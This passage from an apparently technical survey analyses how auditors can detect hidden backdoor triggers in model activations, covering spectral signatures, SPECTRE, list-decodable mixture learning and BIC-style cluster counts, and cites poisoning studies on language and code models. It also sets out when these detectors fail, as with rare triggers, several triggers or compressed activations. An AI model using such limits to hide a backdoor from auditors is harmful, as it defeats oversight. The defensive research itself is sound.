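With more data, spectral methods can work at smaller separations, but their guarantees stop improving at a Δ² of order √K, because hierarchical clustering after projection still has to distinguish pairs of rows in K dimensions. For K = 100, √K is 10, and the projection step reaches that level when n = dK, or about 410,000 rows. Smaller separations require a different kind of method.

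### Groups that leave the covariance unchanged

In some arrangements, the covariance matrix contains no information about the groups at all. Put one center at distance r from the origin in each direction along every axis, which makes K = 2d groups, and give them equal shares. In two dimensions the centers lie north, south, east and west of the origin. Each pair of opposite centers adds variance along its own axis, and every axis gets the same amount, so the covariance matrix is

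(σ² + r²/d) I

where I is the identity matrix. This is exactly the covariance of a single round cloud. All its eigenvalues are equal, and no direction stands out however much data the auditor collects.

Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension*, use randomly rotated centers of this kind to prove a higher barrier. When d is at least half of K, low-degree polynomials fail if Δ² is below the order of K/n^(1/4) or √K, whichever is smaller. While K/n^(1/4) is smaller, halving the required Δ² takes 16 times as many rows, compared with four times as many at the BBP transition.

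The fourth moments do differ between directions, since the centers' average fourth power is r⁴/d along an axis but only r⁴/d² along a diagonal. Carpentier and Verzelen give an algorithm related to fourth moments that matches their lower bound for these centers when K = 2d. However, for other arrangements of centers, higher moments don't reveal the groups either. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) takes the centers from an error-correcting code and gets binary data whose moments match those of fair coin flips up to a chosen order. With d = 127, for example, the construction can produce 32,768 groups while matching every moment up to order five.

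### More groups than dimensions

These arrangements are carefully designed, and one might hope that ordinary centers are easier. In a paper from November 2026, Carpentier and Verzelen study centers drawn from a normal distribution when K is larger than d. They find that the number of rows required at small separations depends on the smallest whole number q for which d^(q/2) is at least K. Low-degree polynomials then need about

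n = K² d^(q/2)

rows, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of K. This many rows is also enough, except when d^(q/2) equals K exactly.

The number q is effectively the lowest order of moments that reveals the groups. With 316 groups in 100 dimensions, second moments are not enough, because d^(2/2) is only 100, which is less than the number of groups. The random variation among the 316 centers then outweighs the signal, and extra rows don't help because they don't change the centers. Third moments are enough, because d^(3/2) is 1,000, but they add noise because there are many more of them to estimate. The formula gives 316² × 1,000, or about 10^8 rows. With unlimited computing time, the corresponding figure is dK/log K, or about 5,500 rows.

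The 10^8 figure is only a rough guide, because the factors the theorem ignores matter at this size. It corresponds to Δ² = 1, which is below the statistical threshold of roughly log K = 5.8. For n above K², the barrier for these 316 groups is √d (K²/n)^(1/3). Setting that equal to 5.8 gives about half a million rows, still nearly a hundred times the statistical limit.

An auditor who compresses activations to ten dimensions will often have more groups than dimensions. The computational barrier hardly matters then, since √10 is only 3.2 and comparing distances is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The difficulty comes from the compression, because the centers of 100 groups can span 99 dimensions and keeping only ten discards part of the separation. Principal component analysis also has to find useful directions, so the BBP transition applies again.

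### How strong the evidence is

A low-degree bound proves that one class of algorithms fails, but not that every fast algorithm does. Wein points out that a proof covering every fast algorithm would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

The reason to take these bounds seriously is that they match the limits of known fast algorithms on other problems. In the planted clique problem, the task is to find a group of points, all linked to one another, hidden in a random network. In a network of a million points, exhaustive search can find a clique of about 40 points, while the known fast algorithms need one of about 1,000. Low-degree polynomials begin to fail at the same scale as the fast algorithms. Wein lists many other problems in which the two limits agree.

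Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, is one exception. It can detect a hidden solution to a system of linear equations modulo 2 when low-degree polynomials cannot, but it fails if even a small share of the equations are wrong. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Hopkins therefore conjectured that when low-degree polynomials fail, all fast algorithms fail, for a restricted class of problems. In these problems, the task is to tell whether data contain hidden structure or are pure noise, and the structure is symmetric and survives a little added noise.

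That conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about longer running times, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard one. Mao constructs random networks in which every sufficiently small set of links behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing. A fast test based on the rank of a matrix still recognizes these networks, even after a small fixed share of the links is replaced at random.

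Mao's counterexample depends on an algebraic structure deliberately built into the problem, and normally distributed centers have no obvious equivalent. The conjecture was also about detection, whereas clustering is a recovery problem, and in 2025 Wein knew of no precise conjecture for recovery. Carpentier and Verzelen cite Mao's result and still regard the failure of low-degree polynomials as one of the most convincing signs of a computational barrier. A new algorithm could still succeed below the barrier, but an auditor choosing among existing fast methods should expect them to fail there when there are many groups.

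## How rare a hidden group can be

A trigger may be much rarer than any group in the examples so far, which makes it harder to find. A sample may contain too few triggered inputs to form a cluster. Even if it contains enough, a small group changes the overall covariance so little that ordinary variation can hide the change.

### How many prompts a sample needs

If a fraction ε of prompts carries the trigger, a random sample of n prompts contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is about e^(−nε). If one prompt in 100,000 carries the trigger, a sample of 50,000 has a 61% chance of missing it.

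If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 300,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one triggered prompt, but a cluster needs more than one point. A sample of 3 million includes 30 on average, and a sample needs about 4 million prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least 30. For a layer of width 4,096, the activations of 3 million prompts take up 49 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which is manageable. A table of similarities between all pairs of these prompts would take up 36 terabytes.

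A sample is less likely to include every hidden behavior when a model has several. If a model has ten, each with its own trigger that appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, a sample of 300,000 prompts has about a 60% chance of including at least one example of each. Even a perfect clustering would therefore undercount the behaviors about 40% of the time.

The training-set auditor's data includes the poisoned examples, but they can be a tiny share of it. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting documents in which a trigger word was followed by gibberish. Planting 250 of these documents reliably created a backdoor at every model size, although the largest models trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. Planting 100 did not reliably create one in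 any model. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A random sample would need to cover 12% of that text, or about 31 billion tokens, to contain 30 of the documents on average.

Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also reports single training runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, in which no backdoor worked after the later stages of training.

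### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find a small poisoned group by looking in a single direction:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the activations of all training examples with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find v, the direction in which these activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared coordinate along v.
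5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted.
6. Train a new classifier on the remaining data.

This resembles the projection method, with one direction instead of K and a cutoff instead of k-means. It works if the poisoned group determines which direction v is. Tran and colleagues make this precise by treating the examples with one label as a mixture of ordinary points, with share 1 − ε, and poisoned points, with share ε. Let μ be the overall mean. The two groups are *ε-spectrally separable* if there is a cutoff t for which

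- fewer than a share ε of the ordinary points have |(x − μ)·v| > t, and
- fewer than a share ε of the poisoned points have |(x − μ)·v| < t.

With 10,000 examples and ε = 5%, such a cutoff flags more than 475 of the 500 poisoned examples and fewer than 475 of the 9,500 ordinary ones, so more than half of the flagged examples are poisoned.

Their main lemma gives a condition for this. Let μ_0 and μ_1 be the centers of the ordinary and poisoned groups, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The groups are ε-spectrally separable if

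|μ_1 − μ_0|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixture. Writing g for μ_1 − μ_0, it is

C = (1 − ε)C_0 + εC_1 + ε(1 − ε)ggᵀ

The first two terms contribute at most σ² of variance in any direction. The third contributes ε(1 − ε)|g|² in the direction of g. Because v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along g, which gives

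σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·g)² ≥ ε(1 − ε)|g|²

If |g|² is at least 6σ²/ε and ε is small, then (v·g)² is at least about 5σ²/ε, so the two centers are at least about 2.2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known variance, at most a share ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own center along v. The ranges within σ/√ε of each center don't overlap, so a cutoff between them separates all but at most a share ε of each group. When ε is small, the overall mean is very close to the ordinary center, so the score can measure distance from the overall mean.

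The required distance grows as the poisoned group gets rarer. The last column of the table gives the distance at which a group would start to affect the top eigenvector if both groups were perfectly round. These distances come from the BBP transition with n = 50,000 and d = 4,096.

| Poisoned share ε | Poisoned rows in 50,000 | Distance in the lemma | BBP transition for round groups |
|---|---|---|---|
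| 10% | 5,000 | 7.7σ | 1.8σ |
| 5% | 2,500 | 11.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 1% | 500 | 24.5σ | 5.4σ |
| 0.1% | 50 | 77.5σ | 16.9σ |

In both columns, a group that is a hundred times rarer has to be about ten times as far away. The lemma's distances are larger because it allows for groups of any shape. If ordinary activations vary more in one direction than in the others, the poisoned group has to create more variation than that direction has before v points toward the group. At a share of 0.00016%, the lemma would require a distance of about 1,900σ.

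The lemma assumes unlimited data. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues replace the constant 6 with 10 and require the sample size n to be of order (d log n)/ε. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1%, d/ε alone is about four million.

### Tests on images

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They took images from one class, such as airplanes, and added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L). They then relabeled the images as another class, such as "bird", and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. The method used activations from a late layer of the trained network. It failed when applied to the raw pixels instead, because the mark is too faint compared with the ordinary differences between photographs.

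In two examples, adding poisoned images made one direction stand out, because the largest singular value rose much more than the second. For the bird images alone, the three largest singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. Adding marked airplanes raised the first to 1,613 and the second only to 1,207. Adding marked cars to the cat images raised the first from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031.

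These figures also suggest that the lemma requires more separation than the method needs. The marked airplanes moved the mean activation by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them, they made up one eleventh of the images labeled "bird", so their center was 11 times that distance from the ordinary center, or about 68 units. That is four times the largest standard deviation of the ordinary bird images, while the lemma requires about eight times. For the cars, the ratio is 5.6.

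In the main results with 500 marked images, removing the highest-scoring images left at most seven of the marked ones in the data. Before the removal, the backdoor succeeded on 90% to 99.9% of marked test images. In the worst case with 250 marked images, 57 remained, but retraining still reduced the success rate from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

They also merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", to test whether a more varied label could hide the poison. The method still removed every marked car from that label in all eight runs. When marked pets were labeled as cars instead, at most six remained.

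The procedure doesn't tell the auditor whether there is a backdoor. It removes a fixed number of examples from every label, because the auditor doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With an upper bound of 250 poisoned images, it discards 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total. It would discard just as many from a clean training set.

### Correcting for ordinary variation

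*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens with fewer poisoned images. The researchers put a colored pixel on images of trucks and labeled them "deer". The table compares spectral signatures with their own method, also called SPECTRE.

| Marked images | Attack success without defense | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 |
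| 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

With 125 marked images, the backdoor worked most of the time, but spectral signatures found none of the marked images. These images were separated from the ordinary ones, but along a direction in which deer images vary little. The direction of greatest variance reflected ordinary differences between deer images.

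SPECTRE removes this ordinary variation by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that the variance is 1 in every direction. The rescaling has to use the covariance of the ordinary images alone. Whitening with the covariance of all the images would also flatten the direction in which the marked ones stand out. Since nobody has told the auditor which images are ordinary, SPECTRE estimates their covariance with a robust method, one designed to tolerate a share ε of arbitrary points:

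1. Project the activations onto their top d′ directions, with d′ at most about 100.
2. Compute the covariance, and look for a quadratic function of the data that varies much more than it would under a normal distribution with that covariance.
3. If there is one, remove the points with extreme values of that function and repeat step 2. Otherwise, keep the current covariance.
4. Estimate the mean by a similar procedure, and whiten all the data, including the points set aside in step 3.
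5. Compute an outlier score for each example and remove the 1.5εn highest.

The robust covariance estimate has a theoretical guarantee when the ordinary data are normally distributed, but the guarantee requires about d²/ε² samples. With d = 4,096 and ε = 5%, that is nearly seven billion, and there are only 5,000 deer images. SPECTRE therefore projects the data onto fewer dimensions first. Even 20 dimensions would require 160,000 samples, so the experiments rely on the method working with fewer samples than the guarantee requires.

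After whitening, ordinary images should have a variance of about 1 in every direction, and a larger variance suggests poison. One could score each image by its squared coordinate along the top direction, or by its squared length, which counts all directions equally. Hayase and colleagues use a compromise called the quantum entropy score. If y_i is the whitened activation of image i and S is the covariance matrix of all the whitened activations, the score is

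τ_i = y_iᵀQy_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of S, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Setting α = 0 gives the squared length divided by d′, and with a very large α only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which makes the top direction count about 55 times as much as a direction with a variance of 1. A direction whose variance is halfway between those two counts about 7 times as much as the one with a variance of 1.

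In one test with 125 marked images, SPECTRE removed 124 by whitening with the robust estimate. Whitening with the ordinary sample covariance removed 51, and using no whitening removed none. SPECTRE also worked on attacks in which the attacker distorts real deer images and adds a mark to their corners, so the labels still look correct. It removed every poisoned image whenever the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

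Whitening can also reduce the effect of rarity on the cutoff. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyzes the version of SPECTRE that scores only the top direction. If the ordinary data are normal and every estimate is exact, the cutoff lies between 2.4 and 2.8 standard deviations for ε = 1%, and between 3.2 and 3.5 for ε = 0.1%. The corresponding distances from Chebyshev's inequality are 10 and 32. But the calculation assumes the auditor has already found the right direction, which is harder when the group is small.

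### Guessing the poisoned share

Both methods need a value for ε. Spectral signatures uses it to set the number of examples to remove. SPECTRE also uses it to compute the robust estimate, choose d′ and decide which label the attacker targeted. In the experiments, the researchers knew how many images they had planted. An auditor who expects 50 poisoned images when there are 500 will remove 75 and leave at least 425 in the data.

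Hayase and colleagues varied the number of removed images from zero to twice the number of poisoned ones in three of their attacks. Once they had removed as many images as were poisoned, removing more made little difference, because most of the poisoned images were already at the top of the ranking. An auditor could therefore read down the ranking until the suspicious examples run out. But they varied only the number of images removed, so the test doesn't show what happens when the robust estimate itself uses the wrong ε.

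### Several triggers at once

A score based on one direction can also miss hidden groups when there are several. If J triggers have equal shares of the poisoned data, and each shifts activations by the same distance in its own perpendicular direction, each group adds only 1/J as much variance along its direction as a single trigger with all the poisoned data would. If the groups differ in size, v points toward the one that adds the most variance. The other groups are perpendicular to v, so their members score like ordinary inputs. For example, with groups of 4% and 1% shifted by the same distance, an auditor might remove the first and never see the second.

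Hayase and colleagues tested a similar case by splitting the marked images into two or three groups, each marked with a different pixel. With 500 marked images, spectral signatures found 471 when all had the same pixel, 172 when there were two pixels and 147 when there were three. With 250 marked images, the counts were 103, 9 and 0. SPECTRE found at least 237 of the 250 in each case.

Its quantum entropy score helped because it uses more than one direction. With two pixels and 250 marked images, the quantum entropy score missed 30, while scoring whitened images by squared length missed 69 and scoring them along the top direction alone missed 97. Even a single trigger can spread over several directions. With one pixel and 500 images, the top direction after whitening was 36 degrees away from the line between the two centers, and scoring along it missed 118 images that the quantum entropy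 score caught.

The results were less reliable for other classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the attack with 125 marked images on nine other pairs of original and target labels. With one pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of the 125 every time. With three pixels, it removed at most one for three of the nine pairs. In one of these, with marked dogs labeled as cats, the backdoor worked on 53% of test images before the defense and 67% after it. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the marked and ordinary images in an earlier layer. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which hides triggers in small synthetic training sets, also found that SPECTRE worked on only some datasets.

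All the pixels in these tests led to the same wrong label, so they were several triggers for one planted behavior. The tests didn't include unrelated behaviors with different target labels, and SPECTRE's procedure for finding the target label picks only one.

### Rare triggers in code models

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, re-examined spectral signatures on models that write short descriptions of computer code. Their attacker plants a trigger, such as a line of dead code, in Python functions, and the model then describes any function with the trigger as safely loaded from disk. They tested 28 versions of the defense on each combination of three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%), for a total of 252 settings. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at the 1% poisoning rate.

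The number of directions mattered most when the poison was rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack's average success rate was 98% against defenses that used one to three directions and 11% against those that used ten or more. This fits the theory, since a rare group adds little variance and may show up only in lower-ranked directions. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were within the margins of error.

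The comparison between poisoning rates is less clear, because the defenses always removed 10% or 15% of the data. Le and colleagues fixed these percentages because a real auditor is unlikely to know the poisoning rate. When 1% of the data is poisoned, the defenses remove at least ten times as many examples as the attacker planted, so even a mediocre ranking can catch nearly all the poisoned ones. When 10% is poisoned, removing 10% of the data catches them all only if the ranking is perfect.

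Removing most of the poisoned examples may not remove the backdoor. If an attacker poisons 10% of the data and the defense removes 90% of the poisoned examples, about 1% of the remaining data is still poisoned, and 1% was enough for every attack to succeed. Across the experiments, recall, the share of poisoned examples caught, only weakly predicted whether the backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better predictor, at 0.76.

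Le and colleagues judged that the usual settings were not the best in six of the nine combinations of trigger and poisoning rate, although in one of those six the attack failed completely either way. No single configuration was best for all nine. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent 1.5-billion-parameter language model, they poisoned 1% of the data and raised the number of directions from 10 to 50. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50% for one trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for another, but stayed at 100% for the third. They knew the poisoning rate when they chose these settings.

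### When outliers outnumber the hidden group

So far, ε has been the share of poisoned examples, and everything else was ordinary. Real data also contain garbled text, odd formatting and other inputs that belong to no group of interest, and these may be far more common than triggered inputs. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. It models the data as K groups with shares w_1 to w_K, plus a share ε of outliers that may lie anywhere. The triggered inputs would be one of the K groups, and ε now refers only to the outliers.

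If the outliers outnumber the smallest group, no method that returns exactly K centers can be sure of finding every group. Suppose outliers make up 5% of the data and the smallest group 0.5%. The outliers could form ten clusters of 0.5% each, with the same shape as the real group. Nothing in the activations would then distinguish the real group from the other ten clusters. A method that can return only one of the eleven can do no better than pick at random, so it will usually miss the real group.

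The way out is to return a longer list. To guarantee a good estimate of every true center, the list needs at least

K + ε / (smallest share)

entries. In the example this is K + 10, so the auditor has to read ten spurious candidates to be sure of seeing the real group. Knowing K exactly would not shorten the list. Dmitriev and colleagues call this problem list-decodable mixture learning, after a similar idea in error-correcting codes.

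Their algorithm has two stages. The first separates the groups roughly:

1. Make a long list of candidate centers with an existing method, which treats each group in turn as the real data and everything else as outliers.
2. Draw a smaller and a larger region around each candidate, the larger one three times as wide.
3. Look for candidates whose larger region contains at most twice as many points as the smaller one, a sign that the region has captured a whole group. Among these, choose the one with the most points in its smaller region.
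4. Save the points in its larger region as one set, delete those in the smaller region from the data, and return to step 2. When no candidate qualifies, save whatever is left as a final set.

The second stage estimates a center within each set. Since the group's size is unknown, it tries a range of sizes and keeps only the candidate centers with enough points nearby. The final list has K + O(ε/w_low) entries, which matches the minimum up to a constant factor if w_low is close to the smallest true share.

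The algorithm needs w_low, a lower bound on the share of the smallest group, but not ε or the true shares. The main theorem also lists the dimension, the number of well-behaved moments and K as inputs, although no step of the algorithm uses K. An auditor can therefore use the method without knowing how many hidden behaviors there are, but has to decide how rare a behavior is worth looking for. With 5% outliers, the search adds at least 10 candidates for groups of 0.5%, at least 100 for groups of 0.05%, and at least 5,000 for a trigger in one input out of 100,000.

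The error in a small group's estimated center grows with the ratio of outliers to group members. For round normal groups with standard deviation σ, the error is at most a constant times σ√log((w + ε)/w), where w is the group's share of the data and ε is the outliers' share. In the example, this bound is 1.5σ times the constant. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that a substantially smaller error would require a far longer list.

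The guarantee also requires the centers to be at least a constant times σ√log(1/w_low) apart. This distance grows very slowly as groups get rarer, from 2.3σ before the constant for groups of 0.5% to 3.4σ for groups of 0.001%. Spectral signatures need much more separation for rare groups because their lemma makes no assumption about shape. But the guarantee here requires a very large amount of data. The sample size in the theorem is a polynomial in d^t, where t is of order log(1/w_low), or about 5 for groups of 0.5%. With d = 4,096, d^5 is about 10^18.

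Simulations with far less data were more encouraging. Dmitriev and colleagues drew seven normal groups in 100 dimensions, with shares from 30% down to 2%, and added 12% outliers. For lists of the same length, their method located the worst-estimated group more accurately than the earlier list-based method. It matched or beat k-means and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, even though the researchers had tuned both beforehand. The error for a 20% group stayed roughly constant as they lowered w_low further below 20%, so setting it too low did little harm to accuracy. They did not test the method on neural network activations, and they left extending it to groups with different covariances for future work.

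## Rules for choosing the number of clusters

Most clustering methods need the number of clusters, K, as an input, and an auditor looking for unknown behaviors doesn't know it. The usual solution is to run the method with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then use a rule to pick one result. Every such rule replaces the missing number with an assumption about something else, such as the shape of the clusters or the smallest size worth finding.

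### Why the likelihood can't settle it

Let ℓ_K be the highest log-likelihood that a Gaussian mixture with K components can reach on the data. Adding a component never lowers ℓ_K, since setting the new component's weight to zero recovers the K-component mixture. In practice the extra component fits some chance irregularity in the data, so ℓ_K keeps rising. ℓ_K can even become infinite, because if a component is centered on one data point and its variance shrinks toward zero, the density at that point grows without limit.

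Statisticians often use a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether an improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. The test statistic is 2(ℓ_{K+1} − ℓ_K). For ordinary nested models, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples if the smaller model is true. That result requires the true parameters to be a single point inside the allowed range, not at its edge. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018) explains that mixtures violate this condition. If K components are enough, the extra one can have a share of zero, which is at the edge of the allowed range, and its mean and covariance can then take any value. The extra component can also duplicate an existing one. The chi-squared distribution therefore no longer applies, and the auditor can't look up the result in a standard table.

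In 1987, McLachlan proposed fixing this by simulating the statistic's distribution. The auditor fits K components, draws many artificial datasets from the fitted mixture, and computes the statistic on each one. The auditor rejects K if the real data give a more extreme value than nearly all the artificial datasets. Celeux and colleagues note that this test is biased because the simulations use parameters estimated from the same data, and that correcting the bias requires a second layer of simulations.

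*Order selection with confidence for finite mixture models* (2021) instead uses a test that controls false alarms. To test whether K components are enough, the auditor splits the data in two, fits a mixture with more than K components on one half, and computes its likelihood on the other half. The auditor then divides this likelihood by the highest likelihood that any K-component mixture can reach on that same half, and rejects K if the ratio exceeds 20. If K components are enough, the ratio averages at most 1, so it exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. The auditor starts from K = 1 and stops at the first K that the test doesn't reject. With 95% confidence, the true number of components is at least this K.

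### AIC and BIC

Most analysts subtract a penalty for complexity instead of testing. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) select the K that maximizes

AIC: ℓ_K − v_K

BIC: ℓ_K − (v_K / 2) log n

Many textbooks multiply these scores by −2 and minimize them. Here v_K is the number of free parameters. For a Gaussian mixture in which every component has its own full covariance, it is

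v_K = K(1 + d + d(d + 1)/2) − 1

The terms in parentheses count a component's share, mean and covariance. The final −1 is there because the shares add up to 1.

Schwarz introduced BIC in 1978 to approximate the probability of the data under each model, averaged over the possible parameter values. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) also describes it as the length of a two-part message, where the first part states the parameters and the second describes the data given those parameters. With n rows, an analyst can typically estimate a parameter to within about 1/√n, and stating it to that precision adds about ½ log n units to the message.

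A rule is consistent if the probability that it selects the true K approaches 1 as n grows. Choosing too few components lowers the log-likelihood by a fixed average amount per row, and with enough rows this loss outweighs the penalty in either AIC or BIC. Choosing too many raises the log-likelihood only slightly, by fitting noise, and under suitable conditions this gain doesn't keep growing with n. AIC's penalty doesn't grow either, so the risk of overestimating K never disappears. BIC's penalty grows with log n and eventually exceeds the gain. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) proves that, for mixtures fitted to repeated observations, BIC is consistent and AIC is not.

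Keribin proved in 2000 that BIC is consistent for a class of mixtures, provided the auditor sets an upper limit on K in advance. The proof requires component densities with up to five derivatives, among other conditions. In *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) prove consistency under much weaker conditions by making the penalty slightly larger. One version raises log n to the power 1.02, which adds about 5% to the penalty at n = 50,000. Another is identical to BIC for up to about 3.8 million rows. For Gaussian mixtures, their theorem requires fixed bounds on the means and on the eigenvalues of the covariances, which also prevent a component from collapsing onto a single point.

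The 3.8 million figure supports using BIC, but it also shows that consistency guarantees little about a particular dataset. A consistent rule can choose any number of clusters on a finite sample, because consistency only requires it to be right as the sample size goes to infinity.

An upper limit on K is awkward because an auditor would have to guess the largest possible number of groups. Mendes (2026), in *Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence*, credits Gassiat and van Handel with removing the limit for mixtures whose components differ only in location. *Consistent Order Estimation and Minimal Penalties* reports in its abstract that log log n is the smallest order of penalty that gives consistency. At n = 50,000, log log n is 2.4 while log n is 10.8. BIC's penalty, which is of order log n, may therefore be larger than consistency requires, and this matters when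 the groups are small.

All these results assume that the components have the right shape. On real data, according to Celeux and colleagues, BIC often selects a large K or even the highest one on offer. They describe an alternative, the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), that also penalizes uncertain assignments. It subtracts the entropy

−Σ_i Σ_k r_ik log r_ik

from the BIC score, where r_ik is the probability that row i came from component k. The entropy is near zero when every row clearly belongs to one component. On 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, BIC slightly favors three components, although the data form two obvious clusters. ICL clearly selects two. The drawback is that ICL can miss real groups that overlap.

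### The cost of a small group

Suppose 250 of 50,000 rows carry a trigger (ε = 0.5%) and the activations have ten dimensions. One more component with a full covariance adds 66 parameters, which increases BIC's penalty by 66 × ½ log 50,000, or about 357. The component improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 357, or about 1.4 per triggered row.

A rough calculation converts this into a distance. Suppose the ordinary rows form one round normal group with standard deviation σ, and the triggered rows form another at distance D. Giving the triggered rows their own component raises the log density of each by about D²/(2σ²), because they no longer lie far from their component's center. It also lowers it by log(1/ε), or 5.3, because the new component has such a small share. The net gain reaches 1.4 at about D = 3.7σ. In higher dimensions the required distance rises quickly:

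| Dimensions | Added parameters | Added penalty | Needed per triggered row | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 357 | 1.4 | 3.7σ |
| 50 | 1,326 | 7,174 | 29 | 8.2σ |
| 100 | 5,151 | 27,866 | 111 | 15σ |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 45 million | 182,000 | 603σ |

In 4,096 dimensions, no realistic group of 250 rows can offset a penalty of 45 million. The group would also be too small to estimate the component's full-rank covariance, which Li and colleagues point out takes at least as many points as dimensions.

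More data helps if the trigger's share of rows stays the same. With 500,000 rows in ten dimensions, the penalty rises only to 433, and the 2,500 triggered rows can offset it with an average log-likelihood gain of 0.17 per row.

A simpler model also reduces the penalty. If all components share one known covariance, each new component adds only a share and a mean. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,097 parameters and a penalty of about 22,000. A group of 250 rows can improve the fit enough to offset this penalty at a distance of about 14σ. By the BBP transition, a group of this size starts to affect the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix at 7.6σ. Between those two distances, BIC would reject the group even though it affects the top eigenvector. *A LASSO-Penalized BIC for Mixture Model Selection* (2012) adapts BIC to high-dimensional data with a penalty that can set unneeded parameters to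 exactly zero.

The other remedy is to compress the activations first, but compression can discard the direction that separates the triggered rows. Principal component analysis is risky because a 0.5% group, even at a distance of 10σ, adds a variance of only 0.5σ² along the line to its center. Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 5σ² in each of ten other directions. Reducing the data to ten dimensions then removes the group's direction unless the group is more than about 28σ away. The deer images in Hayase and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem.

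A random projection doesn't favor ordinary variation, but it shrinks every distance. Going from 4,096 dimensions to ten brings two centers about 20 times closer while σ stays the same, so a group would have to start about 75σ away to end up at 3.7σ. If BIC selects K = 1 after compression, the compression may have hidden the group.

### Scoring the clusters

The next two rules can take their clusters from any algorithm. The gap statistic, from Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, measures how tight the clusters are compared with clusters in data that have no groups. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) gives the formula:

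Gap(K) = E*[log W_K] − log W_K

To compute W_K, the auditor sums the distances between all pairs of rows within each cluster, divides each sum by twice the cluster's size, and adds the results. With squared distances, W_K is the quantity that k-means minimizes. E* is the average over reference datasets, which the auditor usually simulates by drawing rows uniformly from a box around the data. The rule selects the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) − s_{K+1}, where s_{K+1} allows for simulation error.

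Tibshirani and colleagues developed some theory for the gap statistic, and it usually did better than the alternatives in their simulations. But it only scores the clusters that the clustering algorithm produces, and k-means is bad at finding small groups. Splitting a round normal group in half reduces the total squared distance by 0.64σ² per row, while separating a 0.5% group whose center is a distance D from the rest reduces it by only about 0.005D² per row. The halving cut also gets part of that second reduction when it runs between the triggered rows and most of the ordinary ones. So k-means with K = 2 cuts the ordinary rows in half unless the triggered rows are about 12σ away, more than three times the distance BIC needs in ten dimensions.

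At a separation of 6σ, for example, splitting the ordinary rows into two clusters in ten dimensions lowers the within-cluster sum of squares, W, by about 7%. Splitting a uniform cube in half lowers W by 7.5%, and splitting a box stretched to include the triggered rows lowers it more. The gap statistic therefore selects K = 1 and misses the triggered group.

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, extends the comparison with simulated data. If H_K is the total spread within K clusters, the statistic is

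δ_K = (H_{K−1} − H_K) / (H_K − H_{K+1}) − 1

δ_K is large when the Kth cluster reduces the spread much more than the next one does, which produces an "elbow" in a plot of H_K against K. The method computes a p-value for each K by comparing δ_K with its values in data without groups. Several values of K can be significant, which suits data with groups inside larger groups, as when a trigger appears within one topic.

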